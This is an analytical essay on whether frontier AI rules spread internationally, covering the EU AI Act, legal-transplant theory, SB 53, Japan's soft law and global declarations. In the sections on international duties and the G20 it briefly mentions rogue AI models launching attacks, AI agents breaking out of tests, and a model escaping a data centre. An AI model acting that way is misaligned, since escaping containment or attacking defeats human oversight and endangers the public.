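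Apple's decision to keep its Siri AI features out of the EU is also weak evidence of whether a developer would train two versions of a frontier model, because a phone feature is easy to switch off by region. The dispute is about the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires Apple to let rival products work with its devices. A Commission spokesperson said that Apple had asked for an exemption of at least 18 months instead of finding a way to comply, according to a Reuters report quoted in OSnews' *Once again, Apple blatantly lies about the EU's DMA*.

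Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos looks like a more promising example because it involved a safety measure at the frontier. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* notes that the guidance on systemic risk suggests this kind of staged access, and the restriction applied well beyond Europe. But Anthropic said it restricted the release to prevent misuse and give defenders time to prepare, and it might have done the same without the Code.

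None of these cases shows a developer changing a model worldwide because of the Code. A useful test would be a case where the AI Office demanded a mitigation that the developer had resisted. Iradukunda's argument would be much stronger if the developer then applied the mitigation to users outside Europe as well, while limiting it to European accounts would do the same for Christoph's argument.

### How many countries have copied the Act

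Few legislatures have copied the Act. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, found that Peru had passed two AI laws echoing the EU's approach and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, both of which were stuck. Norway was incorporating the Act into its own law. South Korea had borrowed the EU's language of risk and transparency but not its heavy checks before launch, and it capped fines at 30 million won (about €21,000 by Bologa's conversion). The United Kingdom, Japan, Australia, Singapore and others had chosen lighter approaches.

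Her count appears to date from 2025 and covers the whole Act, most of which does not concern frontier models. The mapping by Schwab and colleagues, from August 2026, is a better guide to the frontier rules. Outside the EU, only South Korea imposes a duty based on a property of the model itself, and it uses a different compute threshold. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would require developers to evaluate models, assess systemic risks and report incidents, but none had become law.

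Bologa collects several explanations. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo blames the complexity of the Act, which combines product-safety checks, fundamental-rights tests and voluntary codes in one statute. Marco Almada and Anca Radu point out that the EU acted before international talks had produced much agreement. Compliance also costs money before a company has sold anything, and many governments expect more benefit than harm from AI. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* adds that, in such a fast-changing field, others will treat a law as a model only if it is good.

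Crum doubts that the EU is leading other governments at all. He prefers the theory of experimentalist governance, in which several jurisdictions face the same uncertain problem, try different rules, watch one another's results and copy selectively. If he is right, it isn't a failure that few governments have copied the EU's rules in 2026, because they may be waiting to see what works. The EU may also end up borrowing from them.

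Bologa thought that one spectacular failure could change politicians' minds and make the Act attractive as a ready-made template. The attack on Hugging Face was spectacular, but it happened only months ago, so it is too early to expect new statutes. The EU itself responded in November by renewing its push for a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises.

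### Leicht's objection

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that middle powers can't constrain frontier developers through market law. He accepts that companies can't build wholly separate AI products for Europe, but he sees this as a reason for pessimism. If selling in Europe means changing how a company develops its models, then Europe is in effect regulating American development, and the US government will treat it that way. A developer can ask Washington for help as soon as a rule becomes seriously burdensome.

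Leicht also thinks that spreading rules through market power worked best the first time, with the GDPR. Mid-level officials could settle the details quietly, and companies had built their compliance systems before serious opposition formed. AI now has the attention of presidents and voters, so opposition forms earlier. Leicht wants safety advocates outside the United States and China to work on protecting their own countries against misuse and economic damage. He believes that pushing for foreign control of American companies makes safety policy look like a European import and weakens its supporters in the United States.

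Leicht's prediction hasn't had a proper test. The companies answered the AI Office's first questions, but that took little effort, and he predicts trouble only when enforcement starts to hurt them. American politics also shifted a little in November 2026, when the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centres. This may help less than EU officials hope, because Leicht expected that even a Democratic administration would not welcome European regulation of American AI companies.

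Middle powers can also use their markets in other ways. Schwab and colleagues report that several sizeable economies can influence developers, wherever they are based, by asking for the same evidence when they buy AI systems. Smaller countries could also send their own records of serious incidents to the AI Office, which has powers they lack. That would let them benefit from some of Europe's market power, although the better-resourced partner would probably set the agenda. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) notes that fine-tuning blurs the line between countries that develop models and countries that only use them, so some of the work on a model may take place within a middle power's reach. Leicht's argument is strongest for a dangerous training run in California, which none of these measures would stop.

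### The 2022 forecast and what followed

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung published the best-known forecast in 2022, two years before the EU adopted the Act. They expected both kinds of Brussels effect. The draft they studied did not treat foundation models (an older name for general-purpose models) as high-risk, but they thought a de facto effect was still possible because developers might want products built on their models to meet EU requirements by default. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they also noted that legislators might add rules for such models. Alex Engler's *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, published by Brookings, predicted a more limited effect. As Crum summarises him, Engler expected companies to differ widely in how well they could avoid the rules, separate their European operations or lobby for lenient enforcement.

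Siegmann and Anderljung were right that the Act might come to cover general-purpose models. Engler's caution about other legislatures copying the Act has held up better so far. It is too early to judge the forecast about companies. The duties for high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, were central to the original proposal, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Two leading developers of frontier models have signed the Code, which fits the forecast, but their signatures don't show what they do outside Europe.

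### An American version

The United States has market power too. In June 2026 the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would turn the template that California, New York and Illinois share into federal law and override other state AI laws. Developers would report incidents to a federal centre for AI standards, and independent organisations licensed by that centre would audit their models. The GW Regulatory Studies Center suggests that such a law could eventually give American regulation international influence to match the country's economic power.

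It also calls the draft more demanding than the EU regime, which lets companies declare their own compliance. This comparison is misleading for frontier models because, according to Virkkunen, the Act already requires developers of very capable models to use outside experts for testing.

The claim about reach is plausible, but the mechanism would differ from Bradford's. Most of the leading developers are American, so a federal law could bind them where they train their models, and foreign customers would get the resulting changes. The United States would need to threaten only Chinese and other foreign developers with losing access to its market, if they want to sell there. Leicht's main objection would also disappear, because the government that companies turn to for protection would be the one regulating them. The proposal is still only a discussion draft.

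### What market power can and cannot show

If every frontier developer followed the Code worldwide, that would show that it had been adopted, but not that it works under other institutions. The data on delayed models offer slight evidence that similar rules can have different effects in different places. Britain and the EU have similar data-protection laws, yet companies held back fewer releases in Britain. The researchers attribute the difference to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of how the rules apply to language models. Crum reports a deeper concern from Almada and Radu. The Act tries to protect fundamental rights with methods designed for product safety, and they think these methods are poorly suited to that purpose. If they are right, countries that copy the Act could copy this flaw too.

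Bradford's critics accuse her of assuming that rules have authority because companies follow them. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, say she treats companies' compliance as approval of European values. They point to Meta, which earns roughly a quarter of its revenue in Europe and has been fined heavily for breaking the GDPR, including €1.2 billion in 2023. Meta changed its practices because breaking the rules was expensive. For Mei and Broyde, power is legitimate only if the people subject to it have authorised it through their own institutions, and a company's decision to avoid a fine does not give that authorisation.

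In Bradford's defence, her theory can explain how rules spread without claiming that anyone is obliged to obey them. She defines it in terms of unilateral power, and Greenleaf presents her main idea as a claim about market forces. She also thinks the European approach deserves to win, but her reason, as Crum describes her later book, is that a rights-based system serves citizens better than the American or Chinese alternatives. This argument is about the rules' content, so people can accept or reject it whatever Meta does.

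Mei and Broyde are right that compliance isn't consent, but how much this matters depends on the rule. If a developer protects its weights from theft because of the Code, a user in Kenya is safer and has lost nothing by not being asked. But if European officials decide what counts as harmful manipulation and the developer trains its model to refuse it everywhere, that user has to live with a political judgment made in Brussels and has no vote there to change it.

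## The view that rules depend on the institutions they grew up in

If Kenya's parliament copied California's safety-framework law, Kenya would still lack what gives the law its force in California, such as a state attorney general who can sue the developers and a labour market in which their engineers can afford to resign. Sceptics think most frontier AI rules depend on local institutions and conditions in this way. Their argument comes from comparative law, whose scholars have long disputed whether legal transplants, rules taken from one legal system into another, can work.

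### The carburettor and the kidney

In 1748 the French philosopher Montesquieu wrote that laws should suit the people they are made for so closely that it would be a great coincidence if one nation's laws suited another. He meant constitutions and court procedure as well as private law. He thought laws should fit a country's conditions, such as its climate, soil, religion, manners, livelihoods and form of government.

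Kahn-Freund (1974), in *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law*, asked how much of this list still held. He ranked legal rules by how easily they transfer, on a scale from a carburettor to a kidney. A mechanic can move a carburettor between two cars of the same model and only has to fit it properly, but a surgeon who transplants a kidney has to worry that the new body will reject it. Kahn-Freund put international rules on shipowners' liability near the carburettor, and rules that determine who holds power, such as constitutions and court procedure, near the kidney.

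Kahn-Freund mainly argued that since Montesquieu's time, culture and geography had come to matter less to whether a law could be transplanted, while politics had come to matter much more. England had just reformed its divorce law under strong influence from Australia and New Zealand, even though divorce law might be expected to be hard to transplant. Ireland, next door, still banned divorce in its constitution, which he attributed to the political power of the Catholic hierarchy. Procedure was harder to move than family law. French and German liberals imported the English jury in the nineteenth century, but lawyers in both countries hated it, and both eventually replaced it with mixed panels of judges and lay people. He advised legislators to ask whether a foreign rule existed because of a distribution of power that their own country did not share.

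Kahn-Freund used Britain's Industrial Relations Act of 1971 as a warning. Much of the Act came from American labour law, which assumed that a collective agreement was a formal written contract for a single plant. British agreements were often resolutions of a permanent negotiating body, surrounded by unwritten custom. He expected the transplant to fail, and Parliament repealed the Act in 1974. The repeal is weaker evidence for his view than it seems, because British unions had fought the Act from the start and might have defeated a home-grown law too. He would have answered that the unions were part of the environment. But if any organised opposition counts as evidence that a law doesn't fit its environment, it is hard to see what could prove the theory wrong.

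### Watson and Legrand

The legal historian Alan Watson drew nearly the opposite lesson from history. Teubner (1998), in *Legal Irritants*, summarizes Watson's argument that borrowing is the main source of legal change and has succeeded between societies with very different economies. Lawyers have to argue from authority, so they would rather borrow an existing rule than invent one. Watson, in *From Legal Transplants to Legal Formants*, adds that for most of Western history rulers took little interest in law, which presumably left lawyers free to borrow. One of his examples is the structure of a second-century Roman textbook, which the emperor Justinian's lawyers copied in the sixth century and which later shaped the civil codes of modern Europe.

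Recent AI legislation seems to fit this pattern, since New York and Illinois share California's casualty threshold. But Watson's best evidence comes from private law, such as contract and property. Teubner cites William Ewald's study of how American law changed during the Revolution, which broadly supports Watson on private law but contradicts him on public law. Frontier AI rules are mostly public law, since they give officials powers over companies. Watson's histories are also better evidence of adoption than of transferability. They show that lawyers copied a text, and often that it lasted, but a text can last for centuries while serving a different function from the one it had where it was written.

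The French comparative law scholar Pierre Legrand made that last point into a general theory in *The Impossibility of ‘Legal Transplants’* (1997). He argues that a rule consists of its wording and the meaning that a legal culture gives it. In his view, another country can copy only the wording, so it ends up with a different rule. He therefore calls the term "legal transplant" misleading.

Watson replied by comparing a borrowed rule to a tomato plant that he raises from seed and sells to someone who grows it with different soil, fertiliser and sunlight, where it may flourish or wither. If he understood Legrand correctly, he wrote, Legrand would have to say that it was no longer the same plant. Watson had always accepted that a borrowed rule changes in its new country, so the two men disagreed less than the titles of their work suggest. Neither helps a legislator much, because Watson can't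 say in advance which borrowed rules will fail, and Legrand has no way to tell a harmless change of meaning from one that ruins the rule. Teubner adds that Legrand has trouble explaining the many transfers between Western countries that went quickly and smoothly.

### Why some rules are harder to move than others

Teubner's own account is more useful here because it predicts which rules will be hard to transfer to another country. A rule transfers fairly easily when little outside the law depends on it, but badly when it is tightly coupled to other practices, such as how companies raise money or deal with their suppliers, because those practices don't change when a legislature changes the law.

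Teubner's test case was good faith in contracts. German courts had used the idea to make companies share information, cooperate, and renegotiate when circumstances changed. This suited an economy in which firms, banks and employees expected to deal with one another for decades. British companies had impatient investors and competed harder with one another, and British judges had dismissed good faith as unworkable. Then an EU directive on consumer contracts forced the phrase on them. Teubner called the imported rule a "legal irritant", something that sets off unplanned changes in both law and business. He expected British courts to keep the rule but use it differently from German courts, to restrain the worst conduct of powerful companies instead of helping companies cooperate. He therefore expected the directive, which was meant to make European law more uniform, to create a new difference.

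Teubner kept Kahn-Freund's scale but thought that Kahn-Freund, writing during the Cold War, had overrated politics and underrated the economy. Teubner took his picture of the British and German economies largely from the political economist David Soskice. Soskice and Peter Hall also developed the idea of complementary institutions, which explains why these arrangements hold together. Two institutions are complementary when the presence of one makes the other more valuable. A German company can promise its workers long careers partly because its lenders don't judge it on this year's profits. A British company whose shareholders could sell out after one bad quarter would struggle to keep the same promise.

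Hall and Soskice were explaining economic performance, not safety, and they accepted that different institutions can sometimes do the same job. Their idea still makes the sceptics' argument more precise. A copied rule may be worth much less than the original, even if everyone fully understands it, because the country copying it lacks the institutions that made it valuable.

### How a published safety framework can affect a developer

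A duty to publish safety information depends on supporting institutions more than most rules do, because publishing a document doesn't by itself make a model safer. Someone has to read it and be able to impose consequences on the developer. For example, a Californian developer could publish a framework promising to test whether each new model can help with cyberattacks, then skip the test to meet a launch date.

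If a developer skips a test, the engineer who should have run it is the first to know. SB 53 forbids the developer to punish staff who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger to the authorities, and Haggard and McKinney (2026) note in *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia* that the law's whistleblower protections are already in operation. The engineer could also resign and join one of several nearby competitors, because California's courts refuse to enforce most agreements that forbid such moves.

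If a worried employee talks to a reporter, the published framework makes the story about a broken promise rather than her opinion. Customers and investors may then pressure the managers. Investors who relied on the promise can sue if it misled them, and American procedure makes this unusually easy. Lawyers can combine thousands of small claims into one case, work for a share of the winnings, and demand the company's internal documents before trial. A claimant who loses usually doesn't have to pay the other side's lawyers.

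Finally, California's attorney general can sue to enforce SB 53's publication duties. No one else can enforce them, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. But the attorney general is elected, so a newspaper story gives them a reason to act, and a public lawsuit can cost the developer far more than the fine.

This explains how disclosure could work but does not show that it has. SaferAI gave every published framework low marks, which suggests that public embarrassment has had little effect so far, even in the United States.

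### Which parts of the chain exist elsewhere

The private lawsuit is probably the hardest part to reproduce because it depends on court procedure. Kahn-Freund thought procedure was hard to transplant, writing that "procedural law is tough law". In most of Europe the loser pays a large part of the winner's legal costs, and claimants have less power to demand documents. A legislature can quickly copy a disclosure duty, but it is unlikely to rebuild its civil courts to support private lawsuits over it.

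Investors also differ between countries. On Hall and Soskice's account, German banks and large shareholders learn about a company more through long relationships with it than from what it publishes. A public framework would therefore give them less new information. They may still press managers just as hard in private, which might achieve the same result without the public document.

Protection for employees can weaken when one country borrows it from another, even if both are rich and have strong courts. Kahn-Freund described how Britain's 1971 Act borrowed protection against unfair dismissal from Germany and the United States, where courts could order an employer to take a worker back. The British version offered only compensation, up to a fixed maximum, because English courts had long objected to enforcing employment contracts. A whistleblower has much less reason to speak if she can expect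 only modest compensation instead of her job back. German companies also have works councils, elected bodies of employees whose members are hard to dismiss, so a warning that would reach a newspaper in California might reach management through a works council in Germany.

The main difficulty for a middle power such as Kenya is that the people who know what a developer did, such as an engineer who skipped a test, live in other countries, as do most of the developer's investors. Kenyan officials may also lack the means to act on what they learn. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports critics' worry that European-style rules don't match the enforcement capacity, economies and social norms of many developing countries. It also notes that critics have faulted Kenya's own Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill of 2023 for weak enforcement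 mechanisms, so the problem isn't confined to imported rules.

Of the institutions that make a publication rule effective, the press works most easily across borders. A reporter in Nairobi can read a framework published in San Francisco, and so can a university researcher or an official deciding which system to buy. Kenya doesn't need its own publication duty for that, because California's already puts the document online. Kenya would gain more from people who can read the document critically and from some way to make the developer care about their findings, such as a large government contract.

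### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan chose a law that relies on a different set of institutions. Its parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and most of it took effect a week later, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*. Japan's Cabinet Office justified the law by saying that the country was behind in developing and using AI and that many citizens were worried about the technology. The Act sets out principles, provides for a national AI plan, and creates a headquarters that the prime minister chairs and every cabinet minister belongs to. The table of contents in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025) lists four chapters, none of them about penalties.

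Haggard and McKinney, two former American diplomats, explain that the Act imposes no obligations on developers and leaves the details to guidance from ministries. In administrative guidance, officials ask or advise a company to do something without issuing a legal order, so a company that refuses has broken no law.

Guidance can still work if the company expects to need the ministry again. A firm that wants a licence next year, a public contract, or help in a trade dispute has good reason to agree to a reasonable request. Hall and Soskice class Japan with Germany as an economy in which companies coordinate through lasting relationships, so a firm that ignores the agreed practice may also hurt its standing with other firms. A ministry can also revise its guidance faster than a parliament can amend a statute, which is useful when models change every few months. And a developer may be more willing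 to tell officials about a near miss if they can't fine it for what it reveals.

All this requires officials who understand the models well enough to ask for the right things. Japan has an AI safety institute that evaluates frontier models, and the national plan of December 2025 commits the government to expanding it. It probably also helps if companies believe that stricter rules could follow. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Japan’s AI Promotion Act*, the government signalled in early 2024 that it preferred strong regulation. Developers therefore know that Japanese politicians have considered it.

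That history counts against the strictest version of the sceptics' view. If Japan's institutions had determined that it would pass a soft law, its government would hardly have leaned towards a hard one a year earlier. Like Japan, South Korea has powerful ministries and large, well-connected companies, but it chose a binding law. Institutions seem to affect how well a rule works more than which rule a country picks.

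Whether guidance works on foreign developers is less clear. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a guide for lawyers, reports that discussions in parliament indicated the Act would apply to foreign companies too. But a ministry's request is persuasive because of the company's relationship with its officials, and an American developer with a sales office in Tokyo has a weaker relationship than a Japanese electronics company that has dealt with them for fifty years. Haggard and McKinney expect Japan's guidance to carry weight abroad because the Japanese market is so large. They may be right, but they give no example of a developer changing a model because a Japanese ministry asked.

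The Act would work poorly in a country without these relationships. If a small state adopted it, its ministry would be making requests of companies that never expect to need its help and so have little reason to comply. Copying California's law into Japan could cause a different problem. If companies began to treat each conversation with a ministry as possible evidence in a penalty case, they might say less, and Japan would lose some private warnings in exchange for a published document. Teubner's theory predicts this kind of side effect, although nobody has tried such a transfer.

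Haggard and McKinney advise Americans who want to influence Seoul and Tokyo to aim for "translation, not export". They mean that a safety proposal will do better if it helps these countries sell trusted AI than if it reads like someone else's regulatory model. This is sensible advice for getting a rule adopted, but it is harder to translate a rule so that it has the same effect, because the translator has to know which local institution will do what a lawsuit or a resignation does in California.

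### Whether local institutions matter when the companies are multinational

The obvious reply to the sceptics is that a frontier AI rule has to work for perhaps a dozen companies, whereas a law on marriage or consumer contracts has to work for millions of people with their own customs. Those companies all employ international lawyers who can read any statute and explain it to the engineers. Kahn-Freund himself thought the obstacles to borrowing foreign law were weakest in trade and transport.

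This reply seriously weakens Legrand's argument. If a rule requires a developer to run a specified test before release, it doesn't matter much whether Brazilian and German judges would interpret it through different traditions, because the developer will probably run the test once, in California, and never appear before either judge.

It is a weaker objection to Kahn-Freund, who had already conceded that cultural differences were fading and that power was the remaining obstacle. The developer's lawyers will understand a Kenyan statute, but they will also know that Kenya has few ways to punish the company for ignoring it. Local institutions may even matter more when the company is foreign. A regulator can put pressure on a domestic company through its staff, property and reputation in the country, while a foreign developer that sells access over the internet may have none of these there.

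Countries can also reject rules that govern international business. Britain readily adopted international rules on bills of lading, the documents that accompany goods at sea. But it refused to sign the Geneva Conventions of 1930 and 1931 on bills of exchange and cheques, even though it was as prominent in finance as in shipping. Kahn-Freund attributes the refusal to English lawyers' pride in the code they had written in 1882, and to the fact that the continental rules could protect an innocent buyer of a forged bill, which violated a principle they valued. International merchants used both kinds of document, so the difference lay in what lawyers at home would accept.

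The reply therefore works best for duties that benefit users everywhere and that a developer carries out once, under a government able to enforce them. It works badly for duties that require someone in each country to receive a report, investigate an accident or order a repair.

Drafters of labour treaties faced a similar split and handled it by making some obligations stricter than others. The conventions of the International Labour Organisation, the UN agency for labour standards, strictly oblige states to protect the freedom to form a union. For collective bargaining, which depends much more on how each country organises power, states need only take "measures appropriate to national conditions", and only "where necessary". A frontier AI agreement could do the same, with strict wording for model tests and the security of weights and looser wording for how each state supervises them. But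 a government with no intention of supervising anyone could then sign the agreement and comply with the looser clause by doing nothing.

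## The view that rules for everyone must be negotiated by everyone

Delegates of governments, employers and unions from every member state can vote on a labour convention before anyone asks their country to ratify it. Almost nobody outside California had a say in SB 53, and few people outside Europe had a say in the AI Act. People who hold the fourth view think this matters even when a rule is good and would work anywhere. Kenya may be wise to follow such a rule, but on this view it has a duty to do so only if Kenyans helped make it.

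Okolo and Raji argue this on behalf of what they call the Global Majority, meaning countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania with a history of economic and racial marginalisation. They want these countries to help write agreements from the start, and they object to a kind of inclusion in which the countries attend from the sidelines or "sign onto agreements after they have been drafted". Their complaint combines arguments about consent, knowledge and interest, which call for different remedies.

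### Consent, knowledge and interest

The consent argument is that a rule binds people only if they or their representatives agreed to it. It is strongest when a rule imposes duties on outsiders. If an international requirement obliges Kenya to license data centres or prosecute people who run banned models, Kenyan officials and companies must obey it, so they can fairly ask who agreed to it, and the remedy is a right to refuse it.

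States already have some duties they never agreed to, so consent can't be the only source of their obligations. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters killed British sailors. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had warned nobody. It based the duty to warn on general principles, not a treaty. One was a state's obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory against the rights of other states. By the same reasoning, a government that knows a dangerous model has escaped from a data centre on its territory should warn its neighbours, even if no treaty requires it to. This reasoning supports only simple and fairly obvious duties. No general principle sets a compute threshold or a 72-hour deadline, so states still need a procedure they all have reason to accept for settling such details.

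According to the knowledge argument, rule-makers miss harms and needs that people elsewhere would have pointed out. Okolo and Raji describe the African Union's AI strategy of July 2024, which sorts risks by the harm they could do to African societies. It covers electronic waste, data centres that threaten the water supply, bias, data-protection failures, unemployment, unequal access to AI, and the erosion of indigenous knowledge. Okolo and Raji connect the environmental risks to pollution from mining in Congo and oil spills in Nigeria, which they blame mainly on foreign companies. California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include any of these harms.

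A defender of SB 53 could answer that the law addresses catastrophes, and that a country can deal with water use in its planning law. That is fair, but local knowledge can also matter for catastrophes. A developer that tests in English whether its model refuses to help with a weapon may not find out how the model answers in Hausa, which a Nigerian tester would probably think to check. Still, this argument doesn't give everyone a claim to a vote, because rule-makers can get the information they lack by consulting people and listening to them.

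Lawmakers may have reasons not to listen to other countries. The interest argument holds that a home country will write rules that suit its own companies. American state laws give this argument some support, since legislators in New York and California dropped the mandatory outside evaluation that earlier drafts contained. Chinese state media have made the accusation more bluntly. Business Standard reported in September 2026 that an account affiliated with the broadcaster CCTV accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over AI, and criticised Anthropic for keeping its most powerful models from China.

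China also has an interest in making its accusation, because it has its own developers to promote. Governments without a frontier developer are biased in another way, because a strict testing rule would do them little harm unless it delayed products they wanted. If everyone likely to write the rules has an interest in them, the remedy is to divide control over the text among parties with different interests, which goes well beyond consulting them.

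### Who took part in earlier agreements

The record on participation is more mixed than the complaint suggests. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted principles on AI in 2019. Okolo and Raji count four Global Majority members (Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico), while Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay adhere to the principles without being members. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the G20, a forum of large economies, then based its own AI principles on the OECD's. India and Indonesia, which belong to the G20 but not the OECD, therefore endorsed a text that had largely been settled at the OECD.

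The Council of Europe's AI convention is a better example of early participation, at least for Latin America. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay all helped negotiate it. Yet Okolo and Raji found that no Global Majority country had signed it by July 2025. Uruguay has since signed, according to Golpayegani and colleagues, who counted 18 countries and the EU as signatories in March 2026 but no ratifications. Taking part in negotiations doesn't guarantee agreement, but this isn't a failure from the standpoint of consent, which requires that states be free to refuse.

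The international summits on AI safety included more countries. China, Brazil, India, Indonesia and Kenya signed the declaration from the first summit, at Bletchley in Britain in 2023, according to Computer Weekly. In Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the EU backed a ministerial statement, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They included Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia, the Philippines and Chile, but not China. The signatories agreed that frontier AI could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons. This is evidence that governments outside the rich world share at least one of the fears behind the American and European rules, although signing a statement is much easier than helping to write a law.

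UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has the broadest agreement. In 2021 its member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI, which Golpayegani and colleagues describe as the only international AI document that 193 countries agreed to by consensus. But it is voluntary and addressed mainly to governments, with only "ethical guidance" for companies.

### The Call for Control

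On 21 September 2026, Finland's President Alexander Stubb and Norway's Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre sought broad support for a more demanding proposal, launching *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) at the United Nations. Its 22 initial signatories included two from Finland and Ursula von der Leyen, who signed as president of the European Commission. The rest were leaders or foreign ministers from Norway, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

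The signatories call on companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. Only a government, however, can make a test mandatory. The signatories ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. UN Secretary-General António Guterres endorsed that idea the same day, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

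The demand for independent evaluation goes further than the laws of California and New York. The interest argument would predict this, since most of the signatories have no frontier developer to protect, although the demand would also place little burden on them.

The signatories represent the world unevenly. Eleven of the twenty countries are in Europe, not counting Türkiye, while two are in Africa and none is in Latin America or South Asia. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, as Hindustan Times (2026) noted, and neither did Russia. The Call therefore started without any permanent member of the UN Security Council, although it remained open to other leaders.

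Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). President Eisenhower proposed the atomic agency in 1953, when the United States led the world in nuclear technology, but no government with a comparable position in AI has backed the Call. Hindustan Times points out that the text does not create an agency, set the thresholds or establish a compulsory testing regime. Governments would still have to negotiate all of that.

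### The Carolina Principles

Nineteen days earlier, the United States had won wider support for a text that leans toward the opposite view. G20 ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, endorsed *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). The Principles don't mention AI by name, but the accompanying ministerial statement discusses it at length.

Much of the text is about funding research and getting inventions to market. The ministers say they aim to apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate" and to confine new rules to novel problems that existing law can't adequately address. They also want regulators to consider what people lose when a useful technology arrives late, and to offer supervised trials with exemptions from some rules. They say international cooperation should be voluntary, and that members should develop their own policies and "preserve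 national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies".

The United States had wanted more from the meeting. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that, beforehand, a White House official said the country would press members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. Canada had signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. Unusually for a meeting of governments, the guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, with Elon Musk due to join by video.

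Afterwards, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that getting everyone to agree had been an "enormous amount of work". Business Standard reported that China and Russia had joined the consensus and that the Principles call on governments to avoid creating new regulatory bodies. The published text does not include that call. American negotiators probably dropped it or softened it into the advice not to duplicate existing protections, but they haven't published an account of the negotiations. The EU's Henna Virkkunen did not sound fully persuaded. She said after the meeting that new threats, notably the recent attacks by rogue AI models, would require governments to coordinate closely.

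Lutnick also claimed that "all 20 countries" had agreed, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). That is doubtful, because the G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, and one of the 19 is South Africa. President Trump had announced in 2025 that South Africa would have no part in the 2026 meetings, as EWN's *DIRCO considers SA’s non-invitation to first G20 sherpas' meeting* (2025) reported. In April the United States refused to accredit South Africa's finance minister, according to Bizcommunity's *G20 rift widens as South Africa excluded from key finance discussions* (2026). A senior South African official called the exclusion a breach of G20 rules, since his country is a full member and not a guest. The ministers' statement covers only those "who assembled in Chapel Hill", so Lutnick was probably counting only the members the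 United States had admitted.

The leaders have not yet adopted the Principles. As of early December 2026, their summit was due to take place on 14 and 15 December at Trump's golf resort in Florida, according to Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump*. South Africa is not invited to the summit either.

### How the same governments could support both texts

Australia, Canada, Germany, Türkiye and the EU all belong to the G20, and each had a leader or minister among the Call's first signatories. Within three weeks, they supported both a text that favours light regulation and national control and one that calls for mandatory testing and perhaps a new international institution. Broad endorsement of either text therefore doesn't prove that it is what the world wants.

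These governments didn't strictly contradict themselves. Germany can say that AI agents breaking out of tests are a novel problem that existing law can't handle, so mandatory testing fits the Principles. The United States can read the same sentence as a reason to pass nothing. The EU can keep its AI Act, and China its own rules. It is hard to name any G20 member's frontier AI policy that clearly violates the text. The Call's proposal for an institution is nearly as loose, because a government could comply by spending ten years exploring the idea.

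The number of states that endorsed a text matters less than what any of them would have to change to comply with it. States would have to change almost nothing to comply with the Carolina Principles. Unlike the labour conventions, the Principles contain no strict requirements that a government could be found to have broken.

Loose texts can still have effects. Stan argues that national governments cite agreed G20 language when they act at home. A minister who opposes an AI bill could quote the line about the cost of delay and add that China and the EU accepted it too. This might help the minister win the argument, though the wording wouldn't oblige parliament to drop the bill.

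### Delay, refusal and unelected governments

Universal negotiation is slow. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, criticised the Call, saying that a global agreement takes years and that the companies can carry on undisturbed in the meantime. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions. The Red Lines campaign had asked governments for an enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026. A little over three months before that deadline, the leaders behind the Call were asking states to explore the idea of an institution.

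Spielkamp is right that nobody should wait for a treaty, and supporters of negotiation can agree. The EU can enforce the AI Act against companies that sell in Europe, and the United States can prosecute American companies, without anyone's permission and while other countries negotiate over what should bind everyone. Delay mainly harms the countries that join late. The longer companies build their systems around Californian and European rules, the more expensive those systems become to change, and the more a negotiation open to everyone becomes a discussion of rules that others have already written.

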